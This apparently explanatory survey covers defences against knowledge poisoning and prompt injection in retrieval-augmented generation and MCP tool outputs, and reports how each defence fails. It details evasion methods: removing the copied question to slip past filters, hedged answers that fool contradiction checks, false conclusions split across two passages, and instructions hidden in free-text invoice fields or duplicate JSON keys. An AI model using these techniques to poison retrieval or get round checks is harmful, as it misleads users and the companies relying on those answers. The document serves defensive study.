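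*Ranking Is Not Deciding* tried a much simpler change, deleting only the question at the start of the basic PoisonedRAG passages for NQ. The re-implemented RAGuard missed 19% of the passages with the question and 76% without it, and its AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The retriever still found 93% of the shortened passages, although that share would be lower in a collection of millions than in the 24,295 documents used here. Each result rests on only 40 questions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

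The deleted question had helped RAGuard by making the passage very similar to the user's question, and probably also by making the first half read differently from the second. Without that question, the passage is a few sentences written by GPT-4.

Word statistics can pick up the same clue with less computation. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose FilterRAG, which uses a statistical property of the text to separate PoisonedRAG documents from clean ones, and a machine-learning version of it. They report performance close to that of a RAG system without an attack. According to the survey in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, they give no false positive rate at the threshold they use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* also includes a deliberately crude baseline that checks whether the question appears word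 for word in the document. It caught every basic PoisonedRAG passage on NQ and flagged 2.5% of clean documents, but it missed 88% of the poisoned passages after the question was deleted from them. Any word-based filter tested only on the original passages could therefore owe its success to the copied question.

### GMTP: testing the words that attract the retriever

GMTP, short for gradient-based masked token probability, examines only the tokens that matter most for retrieval. An attacker who optimises a document has to put the unnatural tokens exactly there. The method has four steps:

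1. For each token t, compute g_t, the length of the gradient of the similarity score with respect to that token's vector. A large g_t means that a small change to the token would change the document's similarity to the question a lot.
2. Keep the tokens with above-average values, up to ten of them.
3. Hide these tokens one at a time and have BERT estimate the probability of the original token. BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in blanks from the words on both sides.
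4. Average the five lowest probabilities. This is the P-score. Remove the document if its P-score is below τ, which is a tenth of the average P-score of relevant clean documents.

On NQ with DPR, a common retriever, the average was 0.225, so τ was 0.0225. If the five least predictable key tokens of a travel policy have probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, the P-score is 0.174, which is above τ, so the policy is kept. With probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002, the P-score is about 0.0008, which is below τ, so the policy is removed. Padding should help an attacker less here than it does against a perplexity check, because ordinary padding rarely contains the tokens with the largest gradients.

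GMTP removed at least 96.7% of the retrieved poisoned documents across three attacks, three collections and two retrievers. One of the attacks was AdvDecoding, whose natural-sounding tokens got past the perplexity threshold. With DPR as the retriever, GMTP cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 73–90% to 4–8%.

GMTP's false positive rate was about 5% or less, but its mistakes hurt both retrieval and answers. With the Contriever retriever on MS MARCO and no attack, nDCG@10, a standard score for how well relevant documents rank, fell from 0.515 to 0.386, and the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 59.5%. Relevant documents often rank well because of a rare name or technical term, and such words are hard to guess when hidden, so GMTP probably removes some of the documents most needed to answer a question.

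Poisoned documents are harder to detect when they contain fewer optimised tokens. When PoisonedRAG documents had one optimised token instead of 30, GMTP caught 50% of those retrieved on NQ and 70% on HotpotQA. However, the change also made the documents harder to retrieve, and the NQ retriever found only 282 of the 1,000 planted documents, down from 773.

The GMTP paper did not test naturally written false documents and acknowledges that the method may struggle with them. For example, the basic version of PoisonedRAG puts the question before a false passage that usually repeats the question's main words, so BERT can often fill a blank in the question by copying the word from the passage.

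### Clean text that reads strangely

Tests with no attack under way show how often these filters remove clean text. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whole-text perplexity flagged about 20% of clean texts on NQ, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. A windowed version flagged 9–14%, and RAGuard 3–6%. The re-implementation in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* flagged more in specialised collections:

| Collection | Clean documents flagged by RAGuard |
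|---|---|
| General (NQ) | 6.5% |
| Financial | 10.4% |
| Legal | 10.8% |
| Medical | 11.5% |

With a false positive rate of 11.5%, a filter that checks ten clean documents per question removes about one of them. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also reports that RAGuard has limited effectiveness on technical collections.

These rates are averages over whole collections, and some kinds of text are likely to do much worse. Code contains invented variable names, and a configuration file may hold a long random key that no model could predict. A table gives the model little context for predicting the next number. Lists of staff or suppliers consist mostly of names, each of which is rare. Scanning may turn "hotel limit" into "hote1 lirnit" throughout a page, and each error also makes the words after it harder to predict.

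Many of these tests use GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, so a hotel's ordinary cancellation policy written in Portuguese could score like gibberish. If a company serves several countries, the filter would then remove far more documents for some employees than for others, and an average false positive rate would not show this difference.

RAGuard's comparison of halves has a weakness. Many legitimate documents open with prose and continue with a table, or end with a list of references, so their halves differ even without an attack.

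A company can reduce these errors by keeping separate reference sets for prose, code, tables and each language, and using a scoring model trained on those languages. The studies above don't give separate rates for these types, so the company would have to measure them on its own documents. The limits for tables and code will be loose, so an attacker may be able to hide gibberish there.

### The same score for true and false

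Perplexity can sometimes distinguish text produced by an optimisation algorithm, a chat model, a tired employee or a scanner, because each leaves different traces, but it doesn't measure whether the text is true. Suppose an attacker changes the Lisbon hotel limit in a 200-token policy, and the false figure is a single token to which the model assigns a tenth of the probability of the true one. Ignoring any effect on later tokens, the policy's perplexity is multiplied by 10^(1/200), a rise of about 1.2%. If the false figure is a rounder number, the perplexity may well fall.

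A perplexity score doesn't indicate the writer's intent either. A chat model writes equally smooth prose for an employee drafting the real travel policy and an attacker drafting a false one. A filter that flags low perplexity would flag both policies, while one that flags high perplexity would pass both and block the supplier list.

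## Comparing what different sources say

If the retriever fetches several documents on the same question, a defender can compare their answers and distrust those that conflict with the rest. This can expose a false travel policy that reads as smoothly as the real one but gives a different hotel limit. Clustering embeddings shows only how similar documents are, whereas this check compares what they claim. The check also covers names, places and other claims that a registry of numbers leaves out.

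The comparison has three steps:

1. Extract each document's answer to the user's question, or have a language model infer it.
2. Test every pair of answers for contradiction.
3. Keep the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other.

A natural language inference (NLI) model can do the second step by labelling a pair of statements as entailment (one follows from the other), contradiction or neutral. A document's consistency score could be the number of other documents it doesn't contradict, but the third step selects a whole set at once and needs no threshold for single documents.

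### One poisoned document, then three

Suppose the real hotel limit for Lisbon is €180 and the retriever fetches five documents that all mention a limit. The attacker has planted either one or three of them:

| Document | Limit, one poisoned | Limit, three poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| A | €180 | €180 |
| B | €180 | €180 |
| C | €180 | €480 |
| D | €180 | €480 |
| E | €480 | €480 |

A contradiction graph has a point for each document and a line between each pair of documents that contradict each other. An independent set is a set of points with no lines between them, and the maximum independent set is the largest such set.

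With one poisoned document, the graph has four lines, joining E to each of the others. The maximum independent set is {A, B, C, D}, so the model receives only correct documents. With three poisoned documents, A and B each contradict C, D and E, so the graph has six lines. The maximum independent set is {C, D, E}, and the filter removes both correct documents. Without the filter, the model would at least have received two different limits and might have reported the conflict to the employee.

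The graph doesn't show which side is right. The method assumes that, among the documents that answer the question, the correct ones outnumber the false ones. If B, C and D had been about train tickets, only one correct document and one poisoned document would have answered the question, so neither side would have had a majority.

This makes the assumption harder to meet than it looks. When researchers retrieved documents from Google Search for NQ questions, on average only 31% contained the correct answer word for word. Some of the others probably gave it in different words, but a set of ten documents may still contain only three or four useful ones, and three planted documents could match them in number.

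### ReliabilityRAG

Those figures come from *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which applies the graph method to web search. A language model first answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops any document that yields "I don't know". An NLI model then compares the remaining answers, and the system draws a line between two documents if the NLI model puts the probability that their answers contradict each other at 0.5 or more. The system then finds the maximum independent set and gives the full text of those documents to the model that writes the final answer.

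Ten documents require up to ten preliminary answers, 45 comparisons and a search through 1,024 possible sets. The number of sets doubles with each extra document, but the search still takes only milliseconds for 20 documents.

If there are several maximum independent sets, ReliabilityRAG prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. In an example from the paper, two of five documents are malicious, and both {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are maximum independent sets, so the system picks {1, 2, 3}. Shen and colleagues argue that the top search results are the hardest for an attacker to reach, because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades.

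That argument is much weaker for a company's own document collection, where an attacker can raise a document's rank just by copying the question into it.

### What the guarantee assumes

If the NLI model never makes a mistake, the method works whenever fewer than half of the documents are malicious. The clean documents all agree, so together they form an independent set. Every malicious document contradicts every clean one, so an independent set with a malicious document can't contain any clean documents and must be smaller.

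Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an NLI model that makes mistakes. Let m be the number of clean documents, ε₁ the share of clean pairs that the model wrongly labels as contradictory, and ε₂ the share of contradictions between clean and malicious documents that it misses. At most a fifth of the documents may be malicious, and the error rates must satisfy

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)·e·m),

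where μ is a constant below ½, δ is a small positive constant and e is about 2.718. The chance that a malicious document enters the selected set then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With ten documents, two of them malicious, and μ = ¼, ε₁ must be below 3.1% and ε₂ below about 23%. With 100 documents, 20 of them malicious, the limit on ε₁ falls to 0.3%. The NLI model therefore has to be more accurate when there are more documents. The model used in the paper labels 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Some of its errors confuse entailment with neutral, which does no harm here, so we can't tell from these accuracies whether it meets the limits.

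The theorem also guarantees little for as few as ten documents. One step of the proof shows that the chance of too few clean documents agreeing is at most exp(−μ(m − 1)/6), which is 75% in the ten-document example. Simulations are more informative at this size. With 5% false contradictions and 20% missed ones, malicious documents rarely entered the largest set unless there were more than about three among ten documents, or seven among 20.

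Both the proof and the simulations assume that the NLI model's errors are independent. In practice, they might not be, because a vaguely worded answer could avoid contradicting any of the clean documents.

### Larger sets and an adaptive attacker

For 50 documents, there are too many possible sets to search, so Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, have the model answer from each pair, and build the graph from the answers. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be drawn, because each rank has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it.

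If malicious documents hold 10% of the total weight, a pair is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. A standard inequality then gives at least a 97.9% chance that half or more of the 20 pairs are clean.

Under this weighting, the top document holds about 10% of the weight. Yet when the researchers made that document malicious, it was in the final selection for 61.4% of questions. They note that many of the 50 documents were irrelevant, and removing those greatly increases the top document's share. A malicious document at rank 25 was selected for 12.3% of questions, and one at rank 50 for 0.8%.

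The adaptive test used a kind of vagueness that the proof doesn't cover. The attacker tried to make the model offer both the correct and the false answer as alternatives, because an NLI model rarely labels "A or B" as contradicting "A". With the malicious document at the top, it was selected 72.4% of the time, up from 61.4% under the original attack. Accuracy was nevertheless 57.8%, compared with 55.2% under the original attack. The model usually chose the correct answer when another document supported it.

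Hedging to evade the NLI model also made the attack much less effective against an undefended system. With the malicious document at rank 50, the system answered 33.4% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% under the original attack. Shen and colleagues leave to future work the more serious possibility of a document that leads the model to an innocent answer when read alone and to a false one when read with others.

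### RobustRAG: combining answers instead of choosing documents

The idea of separate answers in ReliabilityRAG comes from RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. In RobustRAG, the model answers from each passage, or each small group of passages, in a separate context, and the system then combines the answers.

Separating the passages matters because one passage in a shared context can change how the model treats all the others. For example, the passage could contain a hidden instruction, or a claim that every other travel policy is out of date. If the model reads each passage alone, a malicious passage can change only the answer based on that passage.

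For multiple-choice questions, this makes a guarantee easy to prove. Suppose an attacker controls two of ten passages and the other eight favour answer A over answer B six votes to two. The attacker can raise B to four votes at most, so A wins whatever the malicious passages contain. If the clean vote is four to three with one abstention, A's one-vote lead is smaller than the two votes the attacker controls, so the attacker can make B win five to four.

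Free-text answers need another step, because "€180" and "180 euros a night" would count as different votes. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those whose count falls below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages.

Suppose the threshold is two and one passage is malicious. A word that no clean answer contains can get only one vote, so it disappears. A word in exactly one clean answer survives only if the malicious passage adds a second vote, so the attacker decides whether it stays. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues generate an answer for every combination of such words and check that even the worst one is correct. (Another version of RobustRAG adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate passages, so no passage can add more than 1 to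 any word's total.)

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. It could certify its answers to 38% of the questions, meaning that no adaptive attacker could make those answers wrong by controlling one passage in ten, the limit used in the main experiments. The success rate of actual attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%.

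Xiang and colleagues state that the problem is solvable only if useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones. They don't break ties by rank or timestamp, because an attacker can manipulate both.

Shen and colleagues compared the two defences using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained an injected instruction. The figures are the percentage of correct answers on NQ and a quality score out of 100 for short biographies:

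| Task and position of the attack | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| NQ, top document | 31.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| NQ, last document | 41.0 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, top document | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, last document | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG does poorly on biographies because its list of keywords leaves out most of what the passages contain. ReliabilityRAG keeps whole documents, so it loses less, but if it selects a malicious document, the final model reads the whole document.

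Both defences call a model about once for each document or group before the final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReliabilityRAG raised the median response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten documents and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50. The model that writes the preliminary answers should have no access to tools, as with Levi's trial summaries.

### TriShieldRAG: three checks with a shared weakness

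A defender could instead hope that several checks on the same set of documents will cover for one another. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested this idea and report in detail how their own system failed. It has three parts:

- An entry filter looks for repetitive wording and for signs of known attacks, such as a word-for-word copy of the target question.
- A trust score combines a document's source label (45%), its consistency with the other retrieved documents (35%) and its relevance to the question (20%).
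- A panel of three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama 3.2 model) reads the remaining documents and votes on the answer.

The consistency score is the share of a document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents, with repeated words matched one for one. A false policy that reads "The Lisbon hotel limit is 480 euros" scores 6/7, or about 0.86, if the other documents contain every word except "480". A second poisoned document with the same figure raises the score to 1. A correct policy that expresses the limit in unusual words could score much lower than the false one in either case.

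Mohanty and colleagues first reasoned that clean documents would have the higher consistency scores as long as they were in the majority, which puts the tipping point at a poison fraction of 0.5. They then measured where poisoned documents began to score higher:

| Collection | Poison fraction at which the score begins to favour poison |
|---|---|
| NQ | 0.214 |
| HotpotQA | 0.251 |
| MS MARCO | 0.558 |

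One poisoned document out of five makes the poison fraction 0.2, which is enough to put the defence at its limit on NQ. Poisoned documents for one question have so many words in common that they dominate the shared vocabulary before they are a majority. MS MARCO differs because its clean passages, which are short extracts from web pages, also share a lot of wording.

The researchers also tried to predict the tipping point from how similar the documents in each group were. Their formula predicted a tipping point below 0.214 for MS MARCO, but they measured 0.558 and withdrew the formula. A company that uses such a score would therefore have to measure the tipping point on its own documents.

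### What happened when the attacker dropped the question

TriShieldRAG cut the attack success rate of the original PoisonedRAG documents on NQ from 79% to 1%. The entry filter accounted for essentially all of this reduction. Each poisoned document contained the target question, which gave it a score of exactly 0.5, the same as the filter's threshold.

Mohanty and colleagues then removed the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title, but left the false passage unchanged. All 500 documents for the NQ questions passed the entry filter. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* found a similar weakness in RAGuard, also by deleting the copied question.

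The defence failed even though the test gave it an unrealistic advantage by labelling the poisoned documents as coming from an untrusted source. This label lowered their trust scores by 0.18 relative to documents from unknown sources. When four of the five documents were poisoned, a poisoned document still had the highest trust score for 32% of NQ questions and 63% of HotpotQA questions.

To see how the panel behaved, the researchers fixed the number of poisoned documents for each of 100 NQ questions:

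| Poisoned documents out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five documents were poisoned, and their answers were then almost always wrong. They come from different companies and were trained differently, but they all read the same context, so they made the same mistake. Their agreement shows that the context is consistent, which is true of a fully clean context and of a fully poisoned one. RobustRAG gets more independent answers from a single model by having it read different passages separately.

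It is less clear why the defence did slightly worse than no defence on NQ. If the models disagree, TriShieldRAG drops the documents with the lowest trust scores and asks the models again. Mohanty and colleagues attribute the worse result to this step, which they say discards clean documents. In the experiment above, however, it discarded clean documents for 11 of the 100 questions when no documents were poisoned and for none when three or more were.

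The panel may be part of the reason. The undefended system used one model, while the defended system took a vote among three. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

### InceptionRAG: a false conclusion that no document states

A contradiction check needs a false claim to compare with a true one. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the model to infer the false claim instead of stating it.

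Suppose the real policy sets a hotel limit of €180 for Lisbon. One document gives a limit of €480 for Porto, and another says that Lisbon and Porto have the same limit. Neither document contradicts the policy by itself, but a model that reads both can conclude that the Lisbon limit is €480.

The attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on 83–90% of questions across three collections when two of the ten passages were planted. On NQ, it succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini and 46% against the older, smaller Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues think stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at connecting the passages.

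Each passage also contains a short optimised phrase that makes it seem authoritative. Without these phrases, the success rate fell to between 40% and 66%. A check for instructions or strange wording might therefore catch some of the passages.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ReliabilityRAG's filter:

| Collection | InceptionRAG, no defence | InceptionRAG, with the filter | PoisonedRAG, no defence | PoisonedRAG, with the filter |
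|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 88.0% | 56.5% | 32.3% | 20.1% |
| HotpotQA | 90.3% | 78.6% | 76.2% | 65.0% |
| MS MARCO | 83.3% | 76.0% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

These figures may understate how well ReliabilityRAG works. Zhang and colleagues describe a graph of contradictions between passages but don't mention the separate answers that the original method compares. In the original, the passage about Porto should yield "I don't know" when the question is about Lisbon, and the system would drop it. The tested version's weak results against PoisonedRAG, which states its false answer openly, also suggest that it was less effective than the original.

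The paper's own defence, HODOR, has the model answer from each document separately and takes a majority vote. This lowered the attack's success rate in all the collections because the model never received the two passages together. It also made the system markedly worse at HotpotQA questions, many of which need facts from two documents. A company's real policy might well say that Lisbon follows the Porto rate, and a system that reads each document separately can't apply that rule if the Porto rate is in another document.

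### When the majority is wrong without an attack

A contradiction graph counts documents, but several documents may repeat a single source. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time and all wrong sources give the same false answer. A majority of five independent sources is then wrong about 6% of the time. But if four of five documents copy the fifth, all five are wrong 20% of the time, and the graph looks just as convincing.

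*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compared two ways of combining 16 reports, all from one piece of original evidence, into an estimate with a range of uncertainty. The range contained the true value 40% of the time when the method treated the reports as independent, and 86% of the time when it took their shared origin into account. Treating the reports as independent was no longer a disadvantage when each report had its own origin.

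An attacker can get one false press release republished on many sites. Density checks would flag the copies as suspicious, but a contradiction graph would count each one as further support. Repetition can also influence a model directly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrases of one claim could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did.

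Choosing the largest consistent set of documents can also exclude newer ones. If the travel policies for 2024 and 2025 both give €180 and the one for 2026 gives €200, the largest consistent set contains the two old policies. In July 2025, the same method could have excluded the new US standard deduction in favor of the old one.

For disputed questions, there may be no correct majority. If six articles conclude that a minimum wage reduces employment and four conclude that it doesn't, the filter removes the four, and the user sees a consensus that doesn't exist. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a system could look for several large consistent sets and present each view, or ask the user to clarify the question.

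When only one document answers the question, the graph is a single point, so the document passes whether it is true or false. With one correct and one poisoned document, ReliabilityRAG keeps whichever ranks higher. An application can at least show how many sources support an answer, so that the user doesn't assume a claim is confirmed just because no other source contradicts it.

### Provenance, dates and independent origins

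Provenance is the record of where a document came from and who changed it. With a reliable record, the company could let its official travel policy override any number of emails and web pages. The record has to come from the storage system, because an attacker can claim any source in a document's text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the claim is unverified.

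Mohanty and colleagues suggest protecting source labels with cryptographic signatures and limiting how many retrieved documents may come from one source. A signature confirms who supplied a document, so it doesn't help if an insider with permission to edit the travel policy changes the policy's limit.

A system can use dates to tell a contradiction from an update if it compares only policies for the same year and uses the one that applies to the trip. Always trusting the newest document is dangerous, because an attacker could put a later date on a false policy. The date the storage system received a file is harder to forge, but an old policy scanned yesterday would look new.

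The system can account for copies by counting origins instead of documents. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a model identify the ultimate origin of each source's support for a claim, called the evidence root. Reposts and articles that repeat the same press release share a root, while separate interviews, measurements or datasets have different roots. A claim passes if its sources have at least two roots.

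In the example with three poisoned documents, C, D and E might all copy one false memo, so they would count as one origin instead of three. If A and B both repeat the official policy, they also count as one origin, and the result is a tie. Counting origins removes the attacker's advantage here, but the company still needs provenance to prefer the official policy.

Removing every copy can also lose information. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends linking the reports of one study while keeping the useful details from each. The paper found that language models gave too much weight to several reports of the same clinical trial, and that recognising the shared trial wasn't enough to prevent this. So it is safer to have ordinary code count the origins once a model or a person has identified them.

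Copied reports are often difficult to identify because many articles don't credit the source they copied. Grouping reports by event doesn't solve this because it would merge independent confirmations with copies, as *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out. Two reporters who attended the same press conference would count as one source. An attacker can also make a false claim appear to have several independent origins by inventing a different interview or measurement for each planted document.

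## Validating structured tool outputs against a schema

A tool result usually comes from a single source, so the defender has no other documents to compare it with. But the defender knows its format in advance. If a company's assistant asks an accounting tool for a hotel invoice, the company can specify which fields the invoice needs and which values each field can take. A program can then check every invoice against those rules before the model reads it.

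Most tools return their records as JSON, a text format built from named values. JSON Schema is the usual language for describing such records, and the version in general use is 2020-12. A schema is itself written in JSON, with keywords such as "type" and "maximum". A validator is a program that applies these keywords to a record and returns valid or invalid.

### From received bytes to a validated record

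The order of the steps matters, because each one relies on the steps before it:

1. Parse the bytes once. The program turns the received text into a data structure and refuses text that is too long, too deeply nested or uses the same field name twice. All later steps work on this structure.
2. Check that every required field is there and has the right type.
3. Check each value against the permitted values, lengths and ranges.
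4. Reject fields that the schema does not declare.
5. Apply rules that involve several fields, for example that the parts of a bill add up to its total.
6. Hand on only the validated object. The program writes new text from the checked structure, gives that to the model and discards the original.

A JSON Schema validator performs steps 2 to 4 in a single call. Step 5 usually needs a few lines of ordinary code. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends much the same order, with types, ranges, lengths and patterns checked first and relationships between fields afterwards. Its advice is mainly about the arguments a model sends to a tool, though.

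### One invoice and five variants

Here is a schema for hotel invoices:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "issued":       { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" },
    "currency":     { "enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"] },
    "nights":       { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 30 },
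    "nightly_rate": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 1000 },
    "total":        { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 5000 },
    "notes":        { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "issued", "currency", "nights", "nightly_rate", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The company adds one rule in code: nights × nightly_rate must equal total. This invoice from a hotel in Lisbon satisfies the schema and the rule, since 3 × 150 = 450:

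```json
{
  "invoice_id": "INV-004182",
  "issued": "2026-11-12",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "nights": 3,
  "nightly_rate": 150,
  "total": 450,
  "notes": "Late checkout agreed."
}
```

Now change it in five ways, one at a time:

| Variant | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | total is the string "450 euros" | Rejected at step 2 |
| Amount out of range | total is 45000 | Rejected at step 3 |
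| Undeclared field | a new field, approved, is set to true | Rejected at step 4 |
| Plausible but false amount | nightly_rate is 170 and total is 510 | Accepted |
| Sentence addressed to the model | notes contains an instruction of under 200 characters | Accepted |

The false amount passes because 170 and 510 are both numbers within their ranges, and 3 × 170 is 510. Step 5 would catch an attacker who changed only the total. To catch one who changed both the price and the total, the company needs a second record of the price, such as the booking confirmation, just as it needs another source to catch an altered number in prose.

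The instruction passes validation because the notes field accepts free text. The schema limits the field to 200 characters, but that leaves room for about 35 words, enough for an instruction. A much lower limit would cut off legitimate notes and still let a short instruction through.

Developers often seem to overlook validating tool outputs. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 92.3% of the tools it examined did nothing to clean external data before it reached the model. According to the paper, this happens because developers treat a valid response from another program as safe for the model to read. Many of the paper's demonstration attacks only required placing fixed text somewhere an outsider could write.

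*How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*, by the security company Arcjet, describes tools that return records of web requests, including paths and headers that an attacker can write. If a summary field quoted the requested path, it would still pass validation as a string. Arcjet therefore builds its summaries only from counters, fixed lists and templates, and puts outsiders' text in a separate object labelled as untrusted. Its tests insert hostile strings into the request data and check that none appear in the trusted fields. Arcjet acknowledges that the labels don't make the model safe, since it can still read and follow the untrusted text. A company that doesn't need the notes can leave them out or replace them with typed values.

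### A rule written in advance

A schema is fixed before any record arrives. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of a future standard that is not yet ready for use, requires that a validation keyword accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself. Outlier and perplexity checks instead estimate what is normal from a reference set, so the same document can pass with one reference set and fail with another.

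A schema doesn't depend on earlier invoices, so a company can use it to check the first one it receives. For the same reason, an attacker can't change what counts as valid by planting false invoices. Checks that compare inputs with a reference set are more exposed, because enough poisoned documents in the set could change what counts as normal.

Schema validation also limits an adaptive attacker, even one who knows the schema. If a field must hold a number between 0 and 5,000, the attacker can only choose the number and can't insert a sentence, however carefully worded. The schema does show the attacker which fields accept text, though.

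A fixed rule doesn't account for how common a value is. A rate of €990 is as valid as one of €150, and a total of €5,001 fails just as one of €5 million does. A person chose those limits, and the validator applies them to every record even if they were chosen poorly.

### What the standards allow by default

Several defaults in JSON and JSON Schema are more permissive than a reader of the schema would expect.

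Unknown fields are allowed by default. *JSON Schema* (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022), the core part of the 2020-12 specification, treats a missing "additionalProperties" as an empty schema, which accepts anything. Without the last line of the invoice schema, the variant with the approved field would pass, and the model might well take the invoice as approved. The keyword applies only to the object in which it appears, so if the invoice contained a nested object for the hotel's address, that object would need its own "additionalProperties": false. When a schema combines several smaller schemas, "additionalProperties" in one doesn't take account of fields declared in the others, so the schema's author has to use "unevaluatedProperties" instead.

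A schema can also accept unintended values when it omits types. API Design Matters' *Master JSON Schema's Subtleties* points out that listing "properties" does not require the value to be an object. A schema with "properties" and "required" but no "type" would accept a bare string in place of the whole invoice. Similarly, "maximum" restricts only numbers, so a total with a maximum of 5,000 but no type could be any string. The widely used validator ajv has a strict mode that helps catch such omissions.

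A schema that gives the issue date "format": "date" may still accept text that isn't a date. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) normally treats "format" as an annotation, which the application can use as it likes. Validators may offer to enforce it, but enforcement must be off by default, and even when it is on, a validator may accept every value. (A separate, optional part of the standard does require enforcement.) The invoice schema therefore uses a pattern for the date. The pattern accepts 2026-02-31, which isn't a real date, so the code for step 5 should also convert the string to a calendar date. Wright and colleagues recommend doing such checks in the application.

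Patterns match anywhere in a string unless the author anchors them. In the specification's example, the pattern "es" matches "expression". In the invoice schema, ^ marks the start of the string and $ marks the end. Without them, the invoice number field, which looks like the strictest in the record, would accept text of any length that contained INV-004182.

Repeated field names have no fixed meaning. Consider a record that contains

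```json
{ "total": 45000, "total": 450 }
```

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard known as RFC 8259, recommends unique names within an object but does not require them. It calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable". Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return both values. Wright and colleagues likewise leave the behaviour undefined in JSON Schema.

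Suppose an invoice record lists the amount twice, first as €45,000 and then as €450. If the validator's parser keeps the last value and the payment program's parser keeps the first, the company validates an invoice for €450 and pays €45,000. If the application passes the original text to the model, the model reads both amounts. Parsing the record once and using that result everywhere prevents this disagreement. The parser itself also has to reject duplicate field names, because once it drops one of the values, no later step can tell that there were two. This will occasionally reject an honest record, since the security firm Bishop Fox has found developers who repeat a name on purpose and use the first value as a comment.

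The type "integer" accepts 3.0, which is harmless here. But many programs store numbers in a format that is exact only for whole numbers up to 2⁵³ − 1, about 9 quadrillion. Two different sixteen-digit invoice numbers can therefore become the same number, so long identifiers should be strings. In the same format, 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.3, so the rule for the total should use whole cents, or it will reject some correct invoices.

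### Output schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Many models now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside programs. Its developer kits recently passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP client, which is part of the application, calls tools offered by an MCP server and passes their results to the model. The server supplies a name, a description and an input schema for each tool, and may also supply an output schema for the results.

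The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, distinguishes duties ("must") from recommendations ("should"). These are the ones that matter for checking results, from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026):

| Action | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an output schema | Optional | – |
| Return structured results that fit the declared schema | Must | – |
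| Validate structured results against the declared schema | – | Should |
| Sanitise tool outputs | Must | – |
| Validate tool results before the model gets them | – | Should |
| Support JSON Schema 2020-12 | Must | Must |

The protocol requires the server, which may belong to a stranger, to return outputs that match the schema, but only recommends that the client protecting the model validate them. An application can therefore skip validation and still follow the protocol. The requirement to sanitise outputs is also vague, because the page on tools doesn't define sanitising.

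Most tools probably have no output schema to validate against. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), Shi, Fu and colleagues collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP projects on GitHub, ranked by popularity. Every tool had an input schema, but only 234 (12.6%) had an output schema. For the rest, a company has to write the schema itself from the documentation and sample results.

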